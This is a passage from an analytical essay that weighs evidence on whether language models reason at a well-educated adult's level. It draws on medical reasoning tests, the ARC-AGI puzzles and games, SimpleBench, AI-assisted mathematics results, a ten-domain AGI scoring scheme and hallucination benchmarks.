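Thapa's team also tested whether models could recover from an early mistake. They began each answer with a wrong suggestion and a note of doubt, then let the model continue. The score of MedReason, a small model trained on medical problems, fell from 50.4% to 24.4%, while o4-mini's stayed at about 74%. MedReason often followed a suggestion it could have rejected, so its original score overstated how well it could reason about the same questions.

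Extra medical training can improve a model's examination scores without improving its work on patients' records. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on tasks drawn from such records, such as choosing a procedure. Several small models whose examination scores had risen with extra medical training did worse on these tasks than the same models without that training. Such gains are close to what Gignac and Szodorai mean by achievement. GPT-5, a general-purpose model, had the highest accuracy on the tasks at 64.1%, so the small medical models' weakness doesn't extend to the best models.

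### Cases that punish habit

Splitting existing questions doesn't rule out that a model recognises the "reasoning" ones as familiar types. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduced mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions in which the familiar response is wrong. The set exploits the Einstellung effect, which the psychologist Abraham Luchins described in 1942. People who have solved several problems by one method tend to keep using it even when it no longer suits the next one.

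One question describes a drowsy patient who takes blood thinners and was born without a brain. Doctors learn to suspect bleeding in the brain when a patient on blood thinners is drowsy, and to order a scan. This patient can't have such bleeding, so the correct answer is to gather more information. In another question, a doubtful blood pressure reading comes from the forehead, where no reading is possible. o1 chose to repeat the measurement and falsely claimed that special cuffs can measure blood pressure there.

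The questions require basic medical knowledge. Kim and colleagues kept a question only if at least two of three physicians considered it reasonable for a new medical graduate. Five other physicians then took the test and averaged 66%. The best models scored significantly lower, with DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%.

o1's result on ordinary examination questions was completely different. Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), an independent ranking, gives it 96.5%, the highest score of any model listed and well above the 95th percentile of human candidates (about 87%). So o1 was ahead of nearly all future doctors on the usual kind of question and 18 points below five physicians on the unusual kind. This reversal is what one would expect if knowledge and familiar patterns were supporting much of its examination score.

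The physicians' average may understate how well doctors can do on these questions. They had two hours, or an average of 72 seconds per question, and more time might have raised their scores. Three were internists, one was a paediatrician and one a neurologist, while the questions covered a dozen specialties, including eye disease and obstetrics. The questions were written to make language models fail, so they exaggerate how often o1 would go wrong with ordinary patients. Kim and colleagues agree that doctors are unlikely to meet these cases in practice.

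Newer models have closed the gap. Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026) gave them the same test in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*. The scores of Claude 4.1 Opus (75.1%), GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast did not differ significantly from the physicians' 66%. On the blood pressure question, GPT-5.1 identified the reading as worthless and based its decision on the patient's condition.

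The comparison is too small to show that Claude was better than the physicians, whose average score had a confidence interval of 55% to 75%. Claude's interval was narrower, at 73.8% to 76.3%, but, as with o1's management cases, much of that precision came from repeating the same questions. Kim's team had also put the questions online, so later models may have trained on them. The improvement still counts against the idea that language models are bound to follow habit. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) had argued that models often fail to use medical facts they have learned because of a deep flaw in their design that increasing model size alone would not fix. If the flaw were that deep, it would be surprising for models of the same general kind to catch up with physicians within about a year.

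Shidara and colleagues also looked at the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong. The top five models were reliably right on 55 to 70% of these, while the physicians averaged 36%. That comparison favours the models, because choosing questions that one group missed guarantees that group a low score. But it shows that the models and the physicians often got different questions wrong.

Recent models still make mistakes of this kind. *MedEinst* (2026) studied cases in which one crucial finding contradicts the usual diagnosis. Some models never mentioned the finding, and others noticed it but still chose the usual diagnosis. GPT-5 sometimes invented a biological explanation to make the finding fit that diagnosis. Doctors also explain away contradictory evidence, and only testing them on the same cases would show whether GPT-5 does it more often.

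### Physicians' skill also depends on knowledge

Calling a model's ability "only knowledge" assumes that human experts have something else, which research on doctors gives reason to doubt. In *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka compared physicians whom colleagues regarded as outstanding diagnosticians with other physicians. Both groups formed a few hypotheses early and tested them against new information, although the researchers had expected the outstanding physicians to reason differently. A physician's success on one case also did not reliably predict success on the next, which later researchers called case specificity. A doctor who is excellent with kidney disease may be ordinary with rashes, mainly because she knows more about kidneys.

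Other theories of expertise also give knowledge a central role. Thapa and colleagues describe one in which clinicians learn "illness scripts", mental pictures of how each disease usually appears, and match patients to them. In routine cases, a doctor may recognise the disease without consciously testing hypotheses. If an experienced physician diagnoses shingles by recognising the rash, it would be unfair to dismiss a model's correct diagnosis for also relying on recognition.

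Case specificity also affects how many cases a test needs. Suppose the correlation between doctors' scores on any two cases is 0.2. The reliability of a test with n cases, meaning the expected correlation between its scores and those from another test of the same length, is

0.2n / (1 + 0.2(n − 1)).

A test with five cases has a reliability of only 0.56, and a test needs 36 cases to reach 0.9. A five-case test, like the one used to assess o1's management reasoning, would therefore rank doctors poorly. If models' results vary as much from case to case, such a test would also measure their general skill poorly.

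Reasoning may still matter in medicine even if knowledge accounts for most of the differences between doctors. Elstein and his colleagues studied people who had all finished medical school, and almost all of them could probably reason well enough for ordinary cases. An ability that everyone in a group has can't explain the differences within it. Height, for example, is a weak guide to who scores most among professional basketball players, partly because nearly all of them are tall, but it still helps in basketball. Likewise, the doctors may all have relied on reasoning that some models lacked. o1's forehead cuff suggests that o1 was one of those models.

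Given this objection, critics of the models need to show that a model does worse than people when stored knowledge is insufficient or misleading. Showing that it relies on stored knowledge is not enough, since physicians do too, and a well-educated person is by definition someone who has learned a lot. On mARC-QA, the models of 2024 did worse than physicians, but four later models did not.

Knowledge and reasoning are still worth distinguishing because they predict different things. A doctor's knowledge of pneumonia predicts how well she will treat her next case of it, but is a weaker guide to how well she would have treated COVID-19 in early 2020, when the disease was new. Physicians then had to work from what they knew of other viruses and of the lungs, and revise their treatment as results came in. A model's excellent scores on known diseases would not alone show how well it could do this.

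An experiment could compare physicians and models on an invented disease. Researchers would give both groups a two-page account of its causes, signs and treatment, including some rules that contradict those for familiar diseases. A short quiz would confirm that both groups had understood the facts. The physicians and models would then diagnose and treat the same fictional patients, some of whom would look like textbook cases of a real disease. Because both groups would have the same knowledge of the invented disease, a model's wider medical knowledge would help little and might mislead it. If the model still matched the physicians, the most likely explanation would be its reasoning.

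## Performance on unfamiliar problems

The invented disease would be new to the physicians and the models, but diagnosing patients would not be. Many unfamiliar problems, including the altered examination questions, similarly combine new details with a known way of working. Tasks in which people have to discover the rules themselves, as with a board game that has lost its instructions, come closer to testing fluid reasoning.

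The three ARC-AGI benchmarks are the best-known tests of rule discovery. Chollet published the first in 2019 alongside his definition of intelligence, and later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs them.

### A rule hidden in coloured grids

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test-taker has to apply that rule to a new grid and get every cell correct. The puzzles need no language or schooling, only basic notions such as objects, symmetry and counting.

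In an invented example, the first pair of grids begins with three shapes on a black background: a red square of four cells, a blue line of three and a single green cell. In the second grid, only the red square has changed, to yellow, so the rule might be that red shapes turn yellow. In the next pair, a blue rectangle of six cells turns yellow while a red line of two and a green line of four stay the same, which rules out colour. The rule might instead be that solid blocks turn yellow, or that the largest shape does. In the last pair, a green line of five cells turns yellow and a red square of four does not, so only the largest-shape rule fits all three pairs. The test grid contains a blue zigzag of seven cells and a red rectangle of six, so the solver should colour the zigzag yellow.

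The solver has to guess which features of a puzzle are relevant and drop a guess when an example contradicts it. Touching cells of one colour may form a shape, for example, or the number of cells may matter and not their position. A memorised answer doesn't help because the next puzzle has a different rule. But because the format stays the same, someone who has done hundreds of these puzzles will have a good idea which rules to try first.

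### o1 and o3 in 2024

In *H-ARC* (2024), LeGris, Vong and colleagues gave the puzzles to 1,729 people recruited through a crowd-working site and allowed three attempts at each puzzle. Participants averaged 76.2% on the easier training puzzles and 64.2% on the public evaluation puzzles.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that AI systems scored below 20% until 2024. In September 2024, o1-preview solved 18% of the puzzles in the "semi-private" set, which the Foundation uses to test companies' models but does not publish. The full o1 solved about a third at its highest setting, for little more than a dollar per puzzle.

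In December 2024 Chollet announced that an early version of OpenAI's o3 had solved 75.7% of the puzzles at about $20 each. With 172 times as much computing it solved 87.5%, which at the same rate would cost more than $3,400 per puzzle. Chollet noted that a person would solve a puzzle for roughly $5. The Foundation later raised its estimate for the cheaper run to about $200 per puzzle.

The score was above the crowd workers' average, although they had answered different puzzles. o3 also had practice that they lacked, since OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, because the Foundation publishes those puzzles for training and tests on others. The record score came from a costly version of o3 that the public never used. The version that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored only 53% at its medium setting.

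### From near zero to 85%

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grid format but made the rules harder. A puzzle might need several steps, or a symbol in one corner might determine how to treat the shapes elsewhere. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), which introduced the next version, reports that people take about 300 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with about 30 seconds for a puzzle from the first version.

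More than 400 untrained people tried the puzzles, and the Foundation kept only those that people could solve. It therefore describes the test as 100% solvable by humans. That figure applies to the group as a whole, and the average participant solved about 60%, according to the Foundation's launch announcement.

Reasoning models initially scored in the low single digits. The best entry in the Foundation's 2025 competition, which limits computing power, reached 24%. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reports that by April 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 85.0% at $1.87 per puzzle, just ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which scored 84.6% at $13.62. Within about 13 months, the best models went from solving almost none of the puzzles to scoring well above the average human participant, and they cost less per puzzle than o3 had on easier ones.

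### Games without instructions

The third version, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. At each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and chooses an action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. There are no instructions. A player might press a key, see a blue block move and infer that she controls it, but still not know the goal. Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The Foundation has made 25 games public and keeps 110 private, 55 for testing companies' models and 55 for its competition.

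The Foundation recruited 486 members of the public without regard to education or special skills. They came to a test centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions and received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. The Foundation excluded sessions in which people clicked through games with little effort.

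A model's score depends on how many actions it needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, its score for the level is

(h/a)²,

with a small bonus for beating the baseline. A model that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25%. Later levels count for more. Take a game with five levels, weighted from 1 to 5, and a baseline of ten actions on each. A model that takes ten actions on the first two levels and 20 on the next two, and never finishes the last, scores (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1 + 0)/15, or about 32%, although it completed four levels out of five.

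The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among only the people who finished it. If two of the ten participants finish, the baseline is the higher of their two action counts, even though the person who set it did better than the other eight. Someone who finishes every level with 50% more actions than the baseline scores 44%. The typical participant would therefore score well below 100%, and a model can score below 100% while playing better than most people.

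These are scores on the semi-private games. The columns differ in how much the surrounding software, or "harness", lets the model keep from one turn to the next:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Notes only | Full reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
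| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The May figure comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the July figure from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues), and the December figures from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels.

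Under the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The developer's harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long histories. As ARC Prize describes it, this harness supplies memory and no advice about the games. The people in San Francisco could also remember their earlier reasoning, so the higher score, from the developer's harness, seems the fairer comparison with them. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, disagrees and treats the 37-point gap between the scores as a reason to discount the higher one. The lower score is still useful for comparing companies' models on equal terms.

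Astra cost much more per game than the human participants did. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. The participants got through about nine games per session, so the Foundation paid them around $20 per game.

### General ability or practice on puzzles

Scores on these tests can rise because models reason better or because developers train them on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles, train it on the correct solutions, and repeat this millions of times. After enough training, few of the rules in the real test would be new to the model.

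The Foundation believes that this happened with its first two versions, by accident or on purpose. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. The model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, which are the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC puzzles. It doesn't show how much of the score depended on them, because people have discussed the puzzles online since 2019.

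Narrow systems have also done well. In the 2026 competition, Yi-Chia Chen's purpose-built system scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from the previous year's 24%, and Faisal reports that a tiny model trained from scratch reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public puzzles for a small fraction of a cent each. They regard this as a modest form of fluid reasoning. But their program can't hold a conversation or write a letter, so success on the puzzles doesn't require an educated person's range of abilities.

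GPT-5.5's fall from 85% on the puzzles to 0.43% on the games is consistent with its having been trained on one format. But some of the early failures on the games occurred because the standard test harness limited what models could do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game with new settings that let it keep its full reasoning between turns. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past that game's first level.

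*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that scores depend more on perception than on planning, because models receive as thousands of numbers what people see as a picture. The Foundation disagrees. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game when researchers supplied a suitable harness, which the Foundation takes as evidence that the model could read the grid. However, that harness let the model analyse its history with code, which may have helped it read the grid as well as plan.

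Some harnesses add more of their designers' thinking to the result. NVIDIA (2026) reports raising Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%, and Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% with slightly older models by having them write each game's rules as a program and test it. Both results are for the public games, which are easier and which designers can study in advance. Zeng and colleagues also reran low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better result. The harness that raised Opus 4.6's score on one game left it at 0% on another, so success on public games is weak evidence of success on new ones.

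Astra's scores are stronger evidence of general ability because it played unpublished games. The Foundation designed these to differ from the public ones and tested for games so alike that one short program could solve both. According to ARC Prize, Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and used them to plan, which is roughly what a careful person would do. Still, OpenAI could have trained the model on games of its own making in the five months after the launch. Tufa Labs' system, built for the contest, scored 72.56% on the private competition games, which suggests that preparing for this kind of game can raise scores substantially.

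Practice can improve general ability, since people who have done many puzzles often get better at new ones. The claim of human-level reasoning therefore depends on how far the improvement extends beyond the practised format. The Foundation plans to release a fourth version in early 2027, aimed at tasks that require inventing new ideas.

### Everyday trick questions

SimpleBench tests more basic reasoning. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained and a collaborator released it in 2024, with more than 200 multiple-choice questions about physical events, social situations and misleading wording. In one question, Beth puts ice cubes into a frying pan over several minutes while an egg is cooking in it. Given the number she adds in some of the minutes and the average per minute, the solver must work out how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The answer is zero,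 because a pan hot enough to fry an egg would melt the ice, but a solver who treats this as an averages problem could instead calculate how many cubes she added.

The SimpleBench question requires only ordinary experience. It is difficult because test-takers must notice that a familiar method doesn't apply, as with the medical questions on which o1 scored below physicians. Unlike the ARC games, SimpleBench doesn't require anyone to discover new rules.

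Nine people without special training averaged 83.7%, while o1-preview scored 41.7%. Random guessing among the six options would score about 17%. Weeks after its release, o1-preview was far behind ordinary people on questions like the one about the ice, although the finished o1 outscored PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 76.4% in November 2025. The remaining gap of about seven points could be chance, because the human baseline includes so few people. The models of late 2026 are much stronger on most other tests, so a 2025 score is a poor guide to how they would do on this one.

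### Open problems in mathematics

A model cannot have memorised the solution to a problem that was still unsolved. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. An unreleased Anthropic model found the argument. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), the company's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

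The problem is about operators, which move the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. An invariant subspace is a line or larger flat region that an operator maps into itself, such as the axis of a turning globe. The zero point and the whole space also count, but they are trivial cases. In a space with complex coordinates and finitely many dimensions, but at least two, every operator has a nontrivial invariant subspace. Mathematicians wanted to know whether this is still true in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind used in quantum mechanics, for every operator that stretches distances by no more than some fixed factor. (The precise question concerns separable spaces and closed subspaces.) The paper proves that it is not, by constructing an operator with no such subspace.

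Earlier mathematicians, including Per Enflo and Charles Read, had built counterexamples in other infinite-dimensional spaces, and the model may well have learned from their work. But specialists also knew that work and had not solved the problem in decades. Human mathematicians also build proofs from known techniques and get credit for finding the combination. Blind trial and error is also an unlikely explanation, because there are astronomically many possible five-page arguments, and the model needed good judgement about which ones to pursue.

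Other results suggest that this one was not a fluke. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. In November, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, though it is harder to judge how much of the reasoning came from the model in that case. Released models have contributed too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that those models solved two open problems in black hole physics.

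Together these results show that language models can do more than retrieve stored answers or fill new numbers into known solutions. They strongly support the premise that the best models reason, at least in mathematics. The proofs are also far beyond the well-educated standard in difficulty, since hardly any graduate could have produced one.

Success at mathematics is weaker evidence of ability on other unfamiliar tasks in a model than in a person. Someone who had proved a famous conjecture could almost certainly learn a simple puzzle game. GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which states that any network without a bridge has a set of loops that together use every link exactly twice, but it scored 7.78% on the ARC-AGI-3 games under the standard harness. Better memory settings raised its score, but we still can't assume that a model that succeeds at the harder task will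 succeed at the easier one.

Mathematics also suits the way developers train reasoning models. The Foundation's paper argues that these models do best where they already have wide knowledge and a computer can check their answers exactly, whereas human reasoning is not bound by knowledge of a field. This overstates the difference, since physicians' success also varies greatly from one kind of case to another. The point about checking is stronger, because a model can discard a thousand failed proofs with little harm and people see only the one that works. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's model had received about 4,000 problems and made progress on roughly 9% of them. That rate is extraordinary for unsolved problems, but it would be far too low for a person's first attempts at ordinary tasks.

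Even the ARC games are simpler than a volunteer's first morning at a food bank. In the games, nothing changes until the player moves, and a new level appears when the player succeeds. The volunteer has no written instructions on which tins go to families with babies, whom to ask about a damaged delivery, or when to bend a rule for an upset visitor. She learns by watching, asking and making small mistakes that she can't undo, and she may never find out whether she handled the upset visitor well.

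## Scoring a model on ten abilities of a well-educated adult

The argument's fifth premise is that a model's level holds across the other abilities a well-educated person has. Puzzles and proofs can't show whether this is true, because they test few of these abilities. A food bank volunteer, for example, can remember a week later which tins go to families with babies, read a smudged label, and understand a colleague calling from the next room.

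In October 2025, Hendrycks and 32 colleagues made the most direct attempt to test that premise. The group included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the AI critic Gary Marcus and the psychologist Kevin McGrew. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and they score models against that standard from 0% to 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

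### Ten domains, ten points each

The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most major intelligence tests now follow. Psychologists built the theory using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well. The top of its three layers is the general factor. Below it are broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning and visual processing, and below those are dozens of narrow ones, such as recalling a list of words after a delay.

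Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory into ten domains and gave each one ten points:

| Domain | A sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the "Big Five" personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a grid of shapes | 0 | 7 |
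| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Memory storage | Recall a phone number two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Find a path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Transcribe speech in a noisy room | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
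| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The narrower abilities within each domain are worth a few points apiece. A model gets all three points for writing if its essays would earn at least 4 out of 6 on the GRE, an American entrance test for graduate school. On the grids of shapes, a model gets no points if it scores below the human median, half the points if it scores above the median, and all of them if it scores in the top tenth of people.

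GPT-5's scores vary even within a domain. In on-the-spot reasoning, it earned full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people know, and half marks for the grids. It scored zero for adaptation, which is tested with a card-sorting task. The player sorts cards by an unstated rule, learns only whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes.

### What the zero for memory storage means

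GPT-5 scored 9 for knowledge because it retained a great deal from its training, but it scored zero for storage because it retained nothing new after a conversation ended.

In one of the storage tasks, the tester introduces several invented people by name, job and hobby. After "48 hours' worth of experiences", the tester opens a new session, switches off search and other external tools, and asks the model which person is the botanist. Other tasks involve a 3,000-word short story, a made-up cipher, and a request to end emails to the user's partner with "Love". A new secretary would manage most of these. GPT-5 scored zero on all three kinds of storage: linking facts, remembering the gist of events and recalling exact wording.

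This weakness is easy to miss in everyday use. A model can refer to anything in its context window, the text it can process at once, so it seems to remember what a user said earlier in the same conversation. Developers can also store documents in a database and have a program add the relevant passages to the model's input. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strength in one area to compensate for a weakness in another.

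Long inputs work well until the context window is full. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, which an assistant who read and wrote 30,000 words a day would fill in 25 days. Search helps only when something prompts the model to look, and it retrieves facts more easily than skills. For example, a nurse is better at calming frightened patients after a month on a ward, but reading her notes would not make her replacement equally good at it.

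People also rely on notes, and we don't consider a lawyer poorly educated because she keeps good files. The difference is that she would still remember her main cases without the files.

Newer systems have better ways of keeping notes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that earlier models summarised their work whenever the context window filled up, and each summary could lose details such as why a repair had failed. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can instead keep notes from one window to the next and search the earlier windows. Whether this would score any points for storage depends on whether built-in notes count as an external tool.

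Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when it kept its earlier reasoning than when it could carry forward only its notes, which suggests that notes are an imperfect substitute for memory. But these games test memory over a single session rather than over days, as the storage tasks do.

### Three ways to combine the scores

GPT-5's ten scores are 90%, 100%, 100%, 70%, 40%, 0%, 40%, 40%, 60% and 30%. Their arithmetic mean is 57%, but their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is zero because one score is zero.

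Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise. Both means belong to a family with the formula

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p),

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. If p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores even more. Fourati's coherence measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. It gives GPT-5 about 24% and GPT-4 about 7%.

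The table shows what each rule assumes, and what would happen if GPT-5's storage score rose from 0% to just 1%:

| Rule | GPT-5 | With storage at 1% | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57% | 57.1% | A point gained in one domain makes up for a point lost in any other |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 39% | Doubling one score makes up for halving another, but nothing makes up for a zero |
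| Coherence measure | 24% | about 36% | Strengths make up for weaknesses only in part |

A model that could store 1% of what an educated adult can would be hardly more useful than one that stored nothing, yet its geometric mean would be 39 points higher. The two stricter rules therefore depend heavily on whether a score is exactly zero, and a test with pass marks isn't precise enough to show that. They also depend on how finely the test divides abilities. When Fourati applies a weighted geometric mean within on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5's score falls from 70% to 19% because it scored zero on adaptation.

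The arithmetic mean has the opposite fault. A model with full marks in nine domains and none for storage would score 90%, although Hendrycks and colleagues say it would have a form of amnesia. The coherence measure would give the same model less than 40%.

The case of Henry Molaison suggests that the better figure depends on the purpose. After brain surgery in 1953, he could form almost no lasting new memories. He still scored above average on an intelligence test, but he needed care for the rest of his life. An average that lets strengths make up for weaknesses describes his performance in an hour of testing fairly well, but a total limited by his weakest ability better predicts whether he could hold a job. Likewise, GPT-5's zero hardly affects its answer to a single medical question but would matter a lot if the model had to follow a patient for a year.

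Fourati argues that 24% is the more realistic total because GPT-5 Pro solved only about 18% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The similarity between the two figures is probably a coincidence, because GPT-5.5 solved 85% of the puzzles by April 2026, while no model with a zero for storage could reach 40% on the coherence measure. Fourati accepts that no single number can fully describe general intelligence, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the whole profile alongside the total.

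### Objections to the scheme

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights because failing on speed and failing on storage each lose ten points, even though a slow system can still learn and one that retains nothing can't build on experience. Reynolds suggests weights based partly on how closely each ability correlates with the general factor in people, for example 14% for reasoning, 7% for storage and 6% for speed. These weights would raise GPT-5's total to about 64%. They would also reduce the penalty for its zero on storage from ten points to seven, which seems inconsistent with Reynolds's argument against equal weights.

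Hendrycks and colleagues reply that reasoning predicts people's other abilities but may not predict a model's, so they had no good reason to give it more weight. The choice has a limited effect, since GPT-5 scores well below 100% and is weak in the same areas under both sets of weights.

Reynolds also objects to testing a model only once, because an ability might depend on a long prompt or a database and disappear without it. Reynolds proposes retesting the model after a delay and without such supports. This would help measure memory, but a model whose weights stay fixed should reason just as well after the delay.

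A deeper objection is that the domains describe people, and skills that rise and fall together in people may not do so in a machine. GPT-5 got full marks for transcribing noisy speech and none for phonetic tasks, such as judging whether two spoken nonsense words rhyme, so its score of 6 for hearing describes neither skill well. Still, using an established theory has an advantage because, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out, a model's developer cannot revise the theory's domains to suit the model. But the researchers who adapt the tests do choose the weights, the conditions for testing memory and the rule for combining scores.

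Hearing and speed are the domains that least belong in a measure of intelligence. A deaf historian would lose at least 12 points, ten for hearing and two for auditory working memory, but would still be a well-educated adult. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks that model first among 74 for intelligence in November 2026. The model accepts only text and images and produces only text, so it would get zero for hearing, six points behind the much weaker GPT-5. That score would matter to a company that wants a model to answer the telephone, but it is little evidence of how well the model thinks.

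Speed depends partly on hardware, so the same model could score higher on faster chips. Speed also conflicts with accuracy. At its highest setting, Fable 5.2 takes almost four minutes to begin its answer. A fast reply is sometimes essential, as when a self-driving car has to avoid a pedestrian, but taking longer to produce a proof doesn't make it less valid.

The scheme specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so anyone can write new examples that a model has not seen. However, the answers are marked manually, so two markers may disagree. Strict pass marks also distort the scores. To earn the two points for visual reasoning, a model must score above 80% on each of five tests, so one that scored 79% on a single test and 95% on the rest would get no points.

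The scheme's top score is also higher than the term "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues write that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area, rather than just someone with a college degree. Full marks require competition-level algebra, multivariable calculus and scoring in the top tenth on the grids of shapes. One point is for producing a short, natural-looking video, which few graduates could do without software. GPT-5's 57% therefore does not mean it has 57% of an ordinary graduate's ability. To find out what graduates score, researchers would have to give a few hundred of them the full set of tests.

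### Which scores have probably changed since GPT-5

The paper covers only GPT-4 and GPT-5. By late 2026, the zero for adaptation is probably out of date, at least for the best models. Hendrycks and colleagues link adaptation to the ARC-AGI-3 games, which Astra played almost perfectly. But models usually receive the games as numbers, so Astra's result is weak evidence about vision.

GPT-5 earned none of the four points for avoiding confabulation, which means stating invented facts as if they were true. One sample question is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, though he never fought there. To earn the points, a model needs a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without using search.

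*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, is a broader test of the same weakness. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and a model may decline to answer. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

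*Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* gives early results for two models. Out of every 100 questions, they imply roughly these numbers:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54 | 40 | 6 | 88% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 33 | 24 | 58% | 10 |

Gemini answered more questions correctly, but it almost always guessed when it didn't have the answer. The net score rewards both correct answers and declining to guess, so the two models scored nearly the same.

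Rates in late 2026 differ widely between developers. In November, Artificial Analysis reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its October figures were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The firm had replaced some of the questions since the previous year, but that could hardly explain a fall from 88% to 4% between two generations of Google's models. Gemini 4 Argon may qualify for the four points that GPT-5 lost, and Astra probably would not, although SimpleQA uses different questions.

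Recalling published questions does not seem to distort these results much. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on the public and private parts of the test and found an average difference of 0.2 points.

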